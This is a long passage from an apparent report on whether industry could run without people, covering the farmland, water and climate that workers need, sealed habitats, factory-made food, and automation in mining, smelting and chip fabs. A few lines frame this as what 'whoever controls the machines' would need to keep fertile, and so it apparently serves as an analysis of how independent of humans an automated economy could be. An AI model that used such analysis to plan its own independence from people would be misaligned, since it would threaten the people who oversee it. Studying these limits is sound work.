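A person drinks a few liters of water a day, but growing that person's daily food takes roughly 2,000 to 5,000 liters. Agriculture accounts for 72 percent of the world's freshwater use, according to Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*, an article on an FAO report. Desalination can supply a mining town's tap water almost anywhere there is power and a coast, but irrigating the town's wheat the same way would be far more expensive, so the workers' food supply still depends on rain and rivers.

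Ecosystems can spread disease, but they can also protect people from it, as vultures did in India. The birds died in huge numbers in the 1990s after eating cattle treated with a painkiller that is poisonous to them. Carcasses then rotted in the open, and feral dogs and rats multiplied. Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (2024) compared districts that had been good vulture habitat with those that had not, and found that human death rates rose by more than 4 percent in the former, or about 100,000 extra deaths a year.

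But living ecosystems also include mosquitoes, which carry the viral disease dengue. The climate's capacity to spread dengue has risen by up to 49 percent since the 1950s, according to Lancet figures in Healthcare Digital's *Lives & Money*. A disturbed ecosystem may be more dangerous to workers than a healthy one or none. Disease control is the easiest of the needs considered here to meet by other means, since sewers, vaccines and window screens provide most of it in rich countries.

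### Heat

Workers can eat food imported from another continent, but the outdoor temperature where they work depends on the local climate. *Climate change and workplace heat stress* (2025), published by the World Meteorological Organization with the World Health Organization, reports that productivity drops by 2 to 3 percent for every degree above 20°C. AIHA's *Report Urges Action on Increasing Heat Stress among Workers Worldwide* (2025) specifies that the 20°C refers to wet-bulb globe temperature, an index that combines air temperature, humidity, wind and radiant heat such as sunlight. On a dry day, it can be well below the temperature on an ordinary thermometer.

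If the relationship is linear, a line crew working in the shade at an index of 30°C loses 20 to 30 percent of its output. Working in the sun typically adds 2 to 3 degrees to the index, according to Down To Earth, which would raise the loss by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Heat caused the loss of a record 639 billion potential working hours worldwide in 2024, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reported from that year's Lancet figures. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the full-time work of about 320 million people. Agriculture is among the most exposed industries, so heat would harm even an air-conditioned chip factory, partly by raising the price of food.

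Enough heat stops work altogether. Physiologists often use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, because it indicates how well sweat can cool a body. (This is a different measure from the similarly named index above.) Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in 2010 that nobody could survive long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C, because the body could no longer shed its own heat.

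Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested the idea on healthy young adults in 2022. Volunteers swallowed a small temperature sensor and did light activity in a chamber while the researchers slowly raised the heat or the humidity. In humid air, the volunteers' core temperature began to climb without leveling off at a wet-bulb temperature of only about 30 to 31°C. In hotter, drier air, this happened at wet-bulb temperatures of 25 to 28°C. At these thresholds the body starts to lose control of its temperature, though they are not the point of death, and heavier work would presumably lower them. A cooled cab protects a truck driver, but someone still has to work outside in the heat when the truck breaks down.

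### The farmland behind ten million workers

The amount of land these needs take up depends on the number of workers, which is uncertain, so the calculation below uses both 10 million and 50 million. It multiplies each number by the world's average cropland per person, which FAO puts at 0.19 hectares in 2023, from a total of about 1,600 million hectares. It then includes workers' families by assuming four people for every worker, a high estimate because many households have two earners.

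| | People to feed | Cropland (million hectares) | Share of world cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million workers | 10 million | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| The same, with families | 40 million | 7.6 | 0.5% |
| 50 million workers | 50 million | 9.5 | 0.6% |
| The same, with families | 200 million | 38 | 2.4% |

Even the largest figure is about the area of Japan. Including pasture triples the land but leaves the percentage unchanged, because the world's total farmland (4,800 million hectares) is also three times its cropland.

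These figures could be too high, because today's average includes land growing animal feed, cotton and biofuel. They could also be too low, because they leave out the farmers, doctors and teachers who serve the workers, along with those people's families, and are based on present yields, which could fall. If the support population were as large as the group it served and yields fell by half, the largest case would still need just under 10 percent of today's cropland.

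Industry may therefore need only part of the biosphere to keep functioning. Most wild species and most farmland could disappear and the workforce could still be fed, provided that the remaining farms had decent soil and a workable climate. Dependence on 200 million people gives whoever controls the machines a practical reason to keep one or two fertile regions in good condition, but not to feed the other eight billion people.

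However, keeping 5 percent of the world's farmland productive could require limits on damage over a much larger area. Rain falling on one country may have evaporated from a forest in another, rivers carry pollution downstream, and greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere. Relying on a single growing region would also put the workforce at risk of famine after one failed harvest, so a cautious planner would want several regions, far apart, with food in storage.

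Industry also directly uses a few materials from living things. Natural rubber resists tearing and heat buildup better than most synthetic kinds, so aircraft and heavy-truck tires still depend on it, and most of it comes from plantations in Southeast Asia. Wooden poles carry many of the world's power lines. Smelters that turn quartz into silicon often add wood chips or charcoal to the furnace. None of these materials looks indispensable. Poles can be made of steel or concrete, coal can replace much of the charcoal, and a machine economy could use tires that wear out sooner or move more freight by rail. These substitutes would take time and cost more, but they involve ordinary engineering, while human workers cannot do without food.

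### Life in sealed habitats

The opposite limit is a workforce that lives without any outside ecosystem. Researchers planning for space travel have tried this on a small scale, by locking people into buildings where plants and microbes renewed the air, water and food. Three of the best-known trials are:

| Habitat | Crew | Duration | Recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Krasnoyarsk, Soviet Union | 3 | 180 days, 1972–73 | Nearly all air, most water, up to about half of food |
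| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 | 2 years, 1991–93 | Most water and about four fifths of food, but oxygen ran low |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 8, in alternating groups of 4 | 370 days, 2017–18 | About 98 percent of materials |

BIOS-3 was a steel chamber of about 315 cubic meters in which wheat, vegetables and tanks of algae grew under lamps. The crew brought in dried meat and stored most of their solid waste instead of recycling it. Biosphere 2 was far more ambitious, with a small rainforest, an ocean and a farm under 1.3 hectares of glass. Over the first 16 months, its oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14.5 percent, which is like breathing high in the mountains, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The carbon dioxide the microbes gave off would have helped the plants catch up, but the bare concrete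 absorbed much of it. The pollinating insects died out, and the crew were often hungry and lost a good deal of weight.

Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University, did much better because its system was simpler. It had crop rooms, mealworms for protein and waste-treatment equipment, but no wild ecosystem to manage. Its result suggests that a few people can live for a year on a small, carefully chosen set of species. Nobody has shown that such a system can support people for decades, or support a whole town.

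All three habitats relied on the industrial economy outside. BIOS-3 took electricity from the regional grid, which a large hydroelectric dam supplied, and Biosphere 2 had its own power plant to keep the greenhouse from overheating. Lamps, pumps and sensors came from factories, and although the crews recycled their water, they could not have made a new pump. A sealed habitat therefore reduces workers' dependence on ecosystems by increasing their dependence on the industry they are there to keep running.

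### Food without farms

Factories can also make food with very little land. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, feeds hydrogen, carbon dioxide and a few minerals to a bacterium in tanks, then dries it into a powder that is roughly two thirds protein. It opened a factory near Helsinki in 2024 with a capacity of 160 tonnes a year. At 55 grams of protein per person per day, that is enough protein for about 5,000 people, so 10 million workers would need some 2,000 such factories for protein alone.

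Chemists can make fats without any organism, as German factories did when they produced an edible fat from coal during the Second World War. *Food Without Agriculture* (2023), by Steven Davis and colleagues, examines how to make fats from natural gas, or from captured carbon dioxide and hydrogen. Carbohydrates are harder to make cheaply, and a full diet also needs vitamins, but no law of nature rules out making all of them this way.

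Supplying enough energy to make food in factories looks feasible. A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day contains about 2.9 kilowatt-hours. If factories could turn a fifth of their electricity into food energy, which is an optimistic guess for a complete diet, each person would need about 5,300 kilowatt-hours a year. The 200 million people in the largest farmland case would need a little over 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or between 3 and 4 percent of the electricity the world now generates.

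The equipment is the larger obstacle. The process needs electrolyzers to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, as well as steel tanks, ammonia and phosphate, and each of these has a supply chain of mines and factories. The people who work in those would also have to eat from the tanks. In the closed table, food would move from farming to the chemical industry, and households would still have to buy it. An owner who began building early could end the workforce's dependence on soil and rain over some decades. Starting after the harvests had failed would be much harder, because the builders would need food while they built the first plants.

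## How far mining and metal production run without people

The more jobs in machine industry that still need a person, the more farmland it takes to feed the workers. Mining comes first in the supply chain, since the raw materials for chips, power lines and the equipment that makes them come from rock. It also suits automation fairly well. Companies have spent decades moving people out of mines to save on wages and prevent deaths, and driverless trucks have hauled ore commercially since 2008.

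Ore goes through eight main steps to become metal. At a large, modern site, people and machines typically divide the work like this:

| Step | Machines alone | People at a distance | People on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Software suggests where to drill | Geologists interpret surveys | Crews drill and box samples of rock |
| Drilling blast holes | Some rigs drill whole rows of holes | One operator watches several rigs | Crews replace worn drill bits |
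| Blasting | Almost nothing | Some firing of charges | Crews load explosives and look for misfires |
| Loading | Some underground loaders | Some shovels | Operators in most shovels |
| Hauling | Driverless trucks and trains | Controllers deal with exceptions | Mechanics, tire fitters and road crews |
| Crushing and grinding | Conveyors and mills | Control-room staff | Crews clear blockages and replace worn linings |
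| Smelting | Temperature and feed control | Some cranes and furnace drills | Crews drain, clean and rebuild furnaces |
| Refining | Handling of metal plates | Control-room staff | Crews find short circuits and clean tanks |

The last column lists the tasks that still need a person in an otherwise automated process. Most of the world's mines have many more such tasks.

### Exploration, drilling and blasting

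KoBold Metals, an American exploration company, uses machine learning to choose where to look for copper and other metals. Crews still have to take a drill rig to the site and bring up rock samples. A mine with twenty years of ore left could do without exploration for a while, but every deposit runs out, so a self-sufficient industry would need to find new ones.

Once a mine is open, rigs drill rows of holes for explosives. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 426 autonomous rigs at surface mines worldwide, 166 of them in Australia. The count includes rigs with the technology installed, whether or not they drill by themselves.

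Blasting has changed least. A crew lowers a detonator and a small starter charge into each hole, pumps in the main explosive and fills the top with gravel. After the blast, someone checks for charges that failed to go off. The explosives maker Orica sells wireless detonators and a machine that lets one operator charge an underground rock face from a protected cab. These products make the crew smaller and safer but do not eliminate it.

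### Driverless trucks

Trucks are easier to automate because they repeat the same routes in a controlled area, as Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Their numbers have risen quickly. The latest count comes from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and the trade publication Mining Technology gives the company's two earlier ones:

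| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |

Nearly all of the growth was in China, where the fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years. In 2025, Mining Technology reported a forecast of nearly 5,000 worldwide by the end of 2030, but the total passed that within a year.

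The latest total may be too high because it includes trucks that are ready for driverless operation but still have drivers. It may also be too low. The China National Coal Association counted more than 4,000 driverless vehicles by the end of 2025, up from 88 in 2020, according to Chen, Cheng and colleagues in *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, a Xinhua report. The association's count is higher than GlobalData's count for China half a year later.

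China Energy News (中国能源报, 2026) reports that driverless trucks achieve 107 percent of human drivers' efficiency at one Chinese mine and 98 percent at another. The Chinese supplier CiDi reports about one remote supervisor per 100 trucks at some sites, but Charles Pitts cautions in the trade magazine Skillings that the ratio depends on traffic, communications and how often something unusual happens.

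Driverless mining trucks still need people to load them. China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025) describes Fu Qiang, an operator at the Heidaigou coal mine in northern China, who loads them with a 700-tonne shovel using a joystick in an office. The work is more pleasant than it was in the dusty cabin he used before, but the shovel still needs its own operator. Even at China's leading mines, extending automation to drills, shovels and bulldozers remains a goal for the next few years, according to China Energy News.

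Rio Tinto's driverless trains carry iron ore from its mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region to the coast. The company kept enough drivers to shunt trains and recover stranded ones, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

Driverless trucks remain a small part of the world's mining equipment. According to Mining Technology, GlobalData has estimated that 4.2 percent of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely controlled. GlobalData puts the share among haul trucks in Australia at well over 10 percent.

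### Underground and coal mines

Satellite positioning does not work underground, where tunnels are narrow and the roof may fall. Li Binghao, a mining researcher at the University of New South Wales, tells Evans that underground mines will probably stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

Coal is a partial exception, because many seams are flat and regular. In longwall mining, a cutting machine runs back and forth along a wall of coal several hundred meters long while a row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof. After each pass, the supports move forward. Software can run much of this cycle.

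China had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines at the end of 2025, with more than 65 percent of the country's coal capacity, according to an August 2026 report in China Energy News. The label doesn't mean a mine is unmanned. In April 2024, China's National Mine Safety Administration (国家矿山安监局) and six other agencies issued *Guiding Opinions on Promoting Smart Mine Construction and Enhancing Mine Safety*. By 2026, intelligent mines were to provide at least 60 percent of coal capacity, but machines were to take over only 30 percent of dangerous and strenuous coal-mining jobs. *Common difficulties and technology upgrade path of coal mine intelligent construction* (2026), a Chinese technical paper, says progress has reached a "mid-level bottleneck", partly because the systems aren't yet reliable enough in everyday use.

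Caojiatan, in Shaanxi province, is among the most automated. It produces 25 million tonnes of coal a year with fewer than 1,100 staff, and China Energy News compares several of its crews with those in conventional mining:

| Work | Conventional crew | Crew at Caojiatan |
|---|---|---|
| All underground work, per production shift | At least 500 to 600 | Under 200 |
| Watching and servicing a 10-kilometer conveyor | 20 to 30 | 3 to 5, on the surface |
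| Operating the coal face | More than 10 | A few |

Not all of these large savings come from automation. Caojiatan's main seam is about 10 meters thick, nearly level, close to the surface and low in gas, and the mine's chairman calls the geology superb. The mine opened only in 2018, so the comparison is with other mines rather than with its own past. The staff total may also omit contractors.

Even in these favorable conditions, close to 200 people go underground each shift. At Xiaobaodang, another mine in the same report, robots inspect an electrical substation and a pump room every two hours and raise an alarm if a part overheats or a switch fails. They replace two attendants per shift. The mine says people still patrol these rooms, though no one is stationed in them.

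### Fewer drivers and fewer workers

Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, shows how many jobs driverless trucks can eliminate. Mining Technology reports that the mine used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers, or four per truck, to run around the clock. Since May 2025, it has run 100 electric trucks without cabs. At the old ratio, these would need 400 drivers. At CiDi's best ratio, one supervisor at a time could watch them all, so four or five people could cover every shift.

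Machines also swap the trucks' batteries in about five minutes, and more than 98 percent of swaps succeed. If each truck needed five swaps a day, a 2 percent failure rate would still mean ten failed swaps a day across the fleet, and most of those would presumably need a person.

Haul truck drivers are only part of a mine's workforce. Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, finished converting its 78 haul trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, and the fleet has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Before the conversion, Mining Magazine reported that the mine's plans also included more than 200 support vehicles working around the trucks. At mines like this, people drive most of the support vehicles, which include graders that smooth the roads, water trucks that keep down the dust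 and mechanics' pickups.

Changing tires alone keeps a crew busy. A large haul truck has six, each up to 4 meters tall and weighing about 5 tonnes. If they last nine months on average, the Roy Hill mine has to replace around 620 a year, or almost two a day. Fitters use a special vehicle to grip each tire, and they work beside the wheel to remove and tighten the nuts. Maintenance of all kinds commonly accounts for 30 to 50 percent of a mine's operating costs, and driverless trucks add sensors and radio networks that also need repair. General-purpose robots might eventually do some of this work.

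Mining companies seldom publish how many of their workers repair trucks, load explosives or sit in control rooms, so outsiders can't say exactly how many people still do each job at an automated mine, but total staffing gives some idea. Rio Tinto designed its Gudai-Darri iron ore mine, which opened in the Pilbara in 2022, to use driverless trucks, water trucks, drills and trains. It still planned for about 600 permanent workers to produce 43 million tonnes a year.

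Many drivers also move to other jobs at the same mine. Boddington, near Perth, became the first gold mine with driverless haulage in 2021, according to its owner, Newmont. Its two pits are now largely empty of people, and former drivers operate equipment from a control room a few kilometers away, as Brissenden (2026) reports in *Automation is growing at Australia's biggest gold mine*. The general manager said the mine had let go some people who wanted to keep driving trucks, but that most had stayed in other roles. (A public relations manager then interrupted to suggest a different answer.)

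Mining employment in Australia grew from roughly 240,000 in 2020 to around 300,000 by the mid-2020s, even as driverless fleets spread. New mines and high metal prices probably explain much of the increase. Employment might have grown more without automation, but so far automation has mostly let the industry produce more rather than operate with fewer people.

The workers who remain may be harder to replace. Learning to diagnose a fault in a driverless fleet takes much longer than learning to drive a truck, which takes weeks or months. Evans notes that enrollment in Australian mining engineering courses has fallen by more than 60 percent in ten years. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, says people who supervise automated systems can lose the skills they need when something goes wrong, as some airline pilots did.

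### Crushing, smelting and refining

After ore leaves the mine, the work moves indoors and becomes more predictable. Conveyors carry the ore to crushers and then to rotating mills, which grind it to powder. When the equipment is running normally, a small control-room staff can oversee the whole process. But the ore wears away the heavy steel plates that line each mill, so every few months crews have to stop a mill and replace its plates. They lift the plates with a mechanical arm, but at many plants people still work inside the mill.

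Bloomberg reported in 2017 that a steel mill in Donawitz, Austria, needed only 14 people to make 500,000 tonnes of wire a year, compared with as many as 1,000 in a similar mill from the 1960s. About 300 others worked in support jobs, including shipping and computing. The mill also starts with solid steel, so the hotter and dirtier blast furnace work has already been done.

Blast furnace crews open a hole every few hours to drain the liquid iron, then plug it with clay. Remote-controlled drills and clay guns keep people farther from the heat, but workers still clear hardened metal and slag from the channels. The furnace's brick lining lasts perhaps 15 to 20 years, and replacing it takes hundreds of people several months.

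Aluminum smelters can't pause for long. They pass a current through hundreds of cells of molten material, which starts to solidify if the power fails for several hours. This happened in December 2016 at the smelter in Portland, Australia, which took months to return to its previous output. In normal operation, crane operators replace each cell's carbon blocks every few weeks, and crews rebuild the whole cell every several years.

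Copper refining is a gentler process, in which plates hang in tanks of acid while an electric current deposits pure copper on them. Machines strip off the finished sheets. People look for touching plates, which cause short circuits, and clean out the sludge, which contains gold and silver that other plants recover.

### Mining by hand

Some metal comes from small-scale miners rather than sites like these. The Intergovernmental Forum on Mining estimated in 2017 that they produced about 20 percent of the world's gold, 25 percent of its tin and 26 percent of its tantalum. In electronics, gold coats electrical contacts, tin is the main ingredient of solder, and tantalum is used in capacitors, small components that store charge.

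In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, people dig some of it by hand. Most estimates put their share at 10 to 30 percent, and that share falls when cobalt is cheap. Diggers sink narrow shafts with picks and shovels, haul up the ore in sacks, and sort or wash it before selling it to traders. Others search for gold by washing gravel over a sloping board, and many use mercury to collect the fine grains. At Rubaya, in the east of the country, hand diggers produce around 15 percent of the world's coltan, the ore of tantalum.

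The capacitors in a driverless truck may still contain tantalum that someone dug out with a shovel. Large mines could take over some of this manual output, but they would take years to build, and some deposits are too small to justify the machinery.

### What happened in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was close to a test of what happens at mines when workers stay home. By one industry count, more than 1,600 mines had suspended production in early April 2020. The number fell to about 730 by the end of the month, as governments relaxed their rules.

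South Africa closed most of its mines in late March 2020, but exempted coal mines that supplied power stations. It let the closed mines return to half capacity in mid-April and allowed full operation in June. In Peru, copper output in April was about a third lower than a year earlier. Chile's mines kept going with fewer people on site, and the country produced almost as much copper in 2020 as in 2019. Codelco, its state-owned copper company, temporarily shut the smelter and refinery at its Chuquicamata mine to limit infections.

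Australia's automated iron ore mines did well during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their record doesn't show that automation was the reason. Rio Tinto shipped about 1 percent more ore from the Pilbara in 2020 than in 2019. Australia had few infections, and the government of Western Australia treated mining as essential, letting key workers in after it closed the state's borders. Companies also moved staff into the state so they could keep working. Mines that used trucks with drivers stayed open under the same rules.

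Cigar Lake, a uranium mine in Canada, is a better test. Its ore is so radioactive that nobody can work next to it, so workers cut it out by remote control with jets of high-pressure water. Cameco, which runs the mine, nevertheless stopped production in March 2020 and reduced the number of people on site from about 300 to 35. Production restarted in September, but Cameco stopped it again from December until April 2021 because it could not be sure of having enough qualified staff. In total, the mine was idle for about nine months.

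A mine can need a crew even when it is closed. The 35 who stayed produced no uranium but kept the mine in good condition, which mattered because groundwater had flooded it twice during construction.

Remote control may also create a new weak point during an epidemic. Rio Tinto coordinates trucks, trains and drills across the Pilbara from one center near Perth, more than 1,500 kilometers away. An outbreak at the center could affect many mines at once, while an outbreak among drivers at one mine would leave the other mines running.

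### If everyone left

If all the workers left a typical open-pit mine with driverless trucks, the shovels would stop, because even remote-controlled ones need operators, and the trucks would stand empty within minutes. The crushers could run on stockpiled ore for hours or days, until the pile ran out or a large rock jammed a chute.

An underground mine that uses block caving would probably run longer without people. Engineers cut away the base of the ore body, and the rock above collapses under its own weight, so the mine needs little regular blasting. At Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in Australia, automated loaders have collected the broken rock and carried it to a crusher since 2015. If the power stayed on, such loaders might keep going for hours, until an oversized boulder blocked a tunnel or a tire burst. Eventually the pumps would fail and the mine would flood.

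The best mines therefore reach the lowest of the four levels, running without people until something breaks, but only for part of their work and for a short time. None can repair itself, let alone replace its own trucks. The sector as a whole doesn't reach even the lowest level, because people still operate most of its machines and many miners work without machines.

If mining stopped, data centers might not be affected for months. Warehouses hold refined metal, recyclers already supply about a third of the world's copper, and a chip contains very little metal. Chip factories would probably run out of specialized chemicals and spare parts before they ran out of metal.

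## How far chip fabrication runs without people

A chip factory, or fab, is closer to running without people than any mine. In the most modern fabs, a wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are built) can go from bare silicon to finished circuits without anyone touching it. The people inside mostly look after the machines. That leaves fewer kinds of work for robots to take over, but the work takes longer to learn than driving a truck, and few other companies could replace the suppliers of the machines and materials.

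### How a wafer moves through a fab

A wafer for advanced chips is 300 millimeters across and goes through a thousand or more steps during roughly three months in the fab. Most of these steps belong to a cycle that repeats for each layer of the chip. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and others clean and measure the result. Engineers call these machines tools.

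Wafers travel between tools in sealed boxes of up to 25. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry each box to the right tool and lower it on belts, and a robot arm inside the tool takes the wafers out. Muratec, a Japanese company that makes these systems, describes routes that link several floors and buildings. Its South Korean competitor SEMES had shipped 10,000 such vehicles by 2024, according to Digital Today.

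Software decides where each box goes next. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says in its annual report for 2025 that it has added AI to this scheduling and extended the transport system to connect separate fab areas. Even the receiving area has few manual jobs left. Employees there used to unpack and deliver the blank wafers by hand, but machines now do 16 of the packing and unpacking steps, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. By January 2022, TSMC had installed these machines in all its 8-inch fabs and largest 12-inch fabs in Taiwan, which eliminated an average of 13 million manual tasks a year.

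Older fabs are less automated. In some, people still carry the boxes, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026).

### What people still do

Maintenance takes up much of the remaining labor. An etching tool, for example, uses an electrically charged gas that slowly eats away parts of the tool's chamber and leaves residue on the walls. Technicians have to stop the tool, let air in, open the chamber, wipe it down and replace the worn parts. They then close it, pump the air out and check for leaks.

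Opening the tool may have changed how it behaves, so engineers requalify it before it is used again. They run test wafers, count stray particles and measure the depth of the etch, then adjust the settings until the results match those from before it was opened. A typical fab has hundreds of tools that need regular, complex maintenance, according to Semiconductor Digest. If a fab had 500 and each needed one such service a month, crews would open about 17 a day.

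Requalification is strict because errors accumulate over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps independently spoiled one chip in 1,000, only 37 percent of the chips would survive. If each step spoiled only one in 10,000, 90 percent would survive.

When too many chips fail, engineers have to find the cause, which may lie hundreds of process steps before the first sign of trouble. In January 2019, TSMC found that wafers at one of its fabs were producing fewer working chips than expected. Its engineers traced the problem to a batch of photoresist in which a supplier had treated one ingredient incorrectly. The automatic transport had been working normally as it carried wafers to be coated with this resist. TSMC scrapped the affected wafers and estimated that the incident reduced that quarter's revenue by about $550 million.

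Crews also connect drums of acid and cylinders of gas, some of which is poisonous or catches fire in air. They maintain the pumps and the water purification plant, and install new tools, each of which needs its own pipes, cables and exhaust ducts. Natural disasters add sudden work. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had staff on hand to inspect its tools, and more than 70 percent of them were running again within ten hours. TSMC is now developing a system to help its automated transport recover faster from earthquakes.

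### Who works at TSMC

TSMC publishes its staff numbers by type of job:

| Job | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

TSMC's four largest sites can process more than 13 million wafers a year. Technicians make up 28 percent of the company's staff. Their number barely grew in a year when the company was expanding quickly, as one would expect if machines were taking over routine work. The number of professionals, presumably mostly engineers, grew five times as fast. More than half of all employees have a master's degree or doctorate.

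The table doesn't show how many people a fab needs from day to day. Many of the professionals it counts develop future processes or work with customers, and production could continue for some time without them. The table also leaves out contractors and the equipment makers' engineers, who do much of the installation and repair.

### Plans for unmanned fabs

Samsung, the South Korean maker of memory chips and processors, has the most ambitious public plan. It aims to run its chip fabs without human workers by 2030, according to a Korean press report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. The first step the article describes is a sensor system that adjusts the charged gas in a tool to treat the whole wafer evenly. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) reports that Samsung announced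 in March 2026 that all its plants, including those that make phones and appliances, would become "AI autonomous factories" by 2030, with humanoid robots arriving in phases.

The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported in November 2026 that Samsung's chip division had set up a robotics team under a vice president, Lee Seok-won. Samsung plans to choose outside robot companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work in its chip fabs from 2028. The robots are meant for work that still needs people, including tool maintenance, parts delivery and building upkeep. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects routine tool maintenance to come first.

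The 2030 goal looks doubtful on this schedule, which would give Samsung two or three years to go from its first maintenance robots to fabs with no staff. Requalifying a tool or tracing a fault is also harder than delivering a part.

Rivals are at an even earlier stage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest memory chip makers, are discussing a common way to charge mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). The talks are among working-level staff and have produced no approved specification or schedule, according to EconoTimes. TSMC describes its robots as a way to make employees more productive.

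In December 2024, the American equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a maintenance robot with an arm on a mobile base that cleans etching chambers and replaces worn parts. Lam said it was already in several advanced fabs. A fab doesn't need one for every tool, since staff can move it to whichever tool is out of service (The Robot Report). Dextro can save technicians from reaching into the chamber, so it may reduce the size of the crew, but a person still controls it remotely (Price 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*).

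Automation has gone further in packaging, the stage at which machines cut finished wafers into chips and seal them in protective cases. Samsung said in 2023 that automated lines at its packaging plants needed 85 percent fewer production workers, though only about a fifth of its packaging lines were automated.

Across the industry, operation and ambition currently compare like this:

| Work | In operation | Planned |
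|---|---|---|
| Moving wafers | Automatic in modern fabs | Mobile robots for older fabs |
| Choosing the next tool | Automatic in modern fabs | More use of AI |
| Cleaning tools and replacing parts | Mostly people, with some remote-controlled robots | Robots at Samsung from 2028 |
| Requalifying tools and tracing faults | Engineers, with software to flag problems | More automatic diagnosis |
| Running a whole advanced fab without staff | No known case | Samsung's reported goal for 2030 |

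### The suppliers behind a fab

An unmanned fab would still depend on its suppliers' workers. The hardest supplier to replace is ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial source of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. An EUV machine has around 100,000 parts. It makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, 50,000 times a second, and steers it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. About 250 engineers took some six months to install the first of the newest models, and ASML stations its own staff near customers' fabs to keep the machines running.

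Fabs also use up materials continuously. TSMC lists five major suppliers, without naming them, for each of five groups of materials: blank wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and wafer-polishing supplies. Having several suppliers protects TSMC if one fails, but it wouldn't help if all of them lost their workers. TSMC also sends its experts to suppliers' plants to train staff, so the purity of its materials depends partly on skills that people teach in person.

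Chip fabs can keep running through some supply interruptions. Two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that many lithography lasers need, shut down after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Neon prices rose steeply, but fabs kept running on stored gas, recycling and supplies from elsewhere. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Japanese companies make about nine tenths of the world's photoresist, yet South Korean fabs avoided a shutdown.

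In both cases, people elsewhere could increase production or approve shipments while the stocks lasted. If its suppliers disappeared, a fab couldn't run for long on stockpiles, however large, because photoresist usually keeps for less than a year, even in cold storage.

### The storm at Spruce Pine

Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town of about 2,000 people, has some of the purest quartz in the world. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, which wear out quickly and must be extremely pure to avoid contaminating the silicon. Two companies in the town, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, supply more than 80 percent of the world's commercial high-purity quartz, according to BloombergNEF figures in Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*.

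Both companies stopped work on September 26, 2024, as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm did little harm to the plants themselves. Sibelco reported in *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities* that its operating facilities had only minor damage, but that restoring power was crucial to restarting them. Floods had also washed out roads and parts of the railroad, and cut off water and telephones.

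The reporter Nathaniel Horwitz visited on October 2 and found neither quarry producing. At The Quartz Corp, Horwitz, in *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, describes walking around for half an hour before meeting anyone. An employee then explained that the others were out helping the community. Residents had cut their own way through fallen trees, and a contractor was using one of the company's excavators to repair a road. At Sibelco, the company airstrip had become a landing zone for emergency supplies, and the director of operations said that helping the town came first. (An investment fund affiliated with Horwitz's publication held shares in other quartz and silicon companies, which gave it a reason to expect a long shutdown.)

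The shutdown was short. Sibelco restarted production on October 10, two weeks after stopping, and announced that shipments had resumed. The Quartz Corp began a gradual restart and expected no interruption in supply. Crews from the railroad company CSX rebuilt about 2 miles of line to restore rail service to The Quartz Corp, FreightWaves' *CSX reopens part of hurricane-damaged rail line to world’s top quartz supplier* reports.

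Automating the quarries would not have kept them open, since robots also need electricity. But people restored the power and cleared the roads, which makes the case relevant to indirect biosphere dependence. A disaster can stop an undamaged plant by cutting off its workers or giving them something more urgent to do. An unmanned quarry would avoid that problem only if machines could also clear a mudslide and restring a power line on a mountainside. The storm didn't test how long chipmakers could manage without Spruce Pine, because both companies had stock to ship and reopened within weeks.

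### Factories in the pandemic

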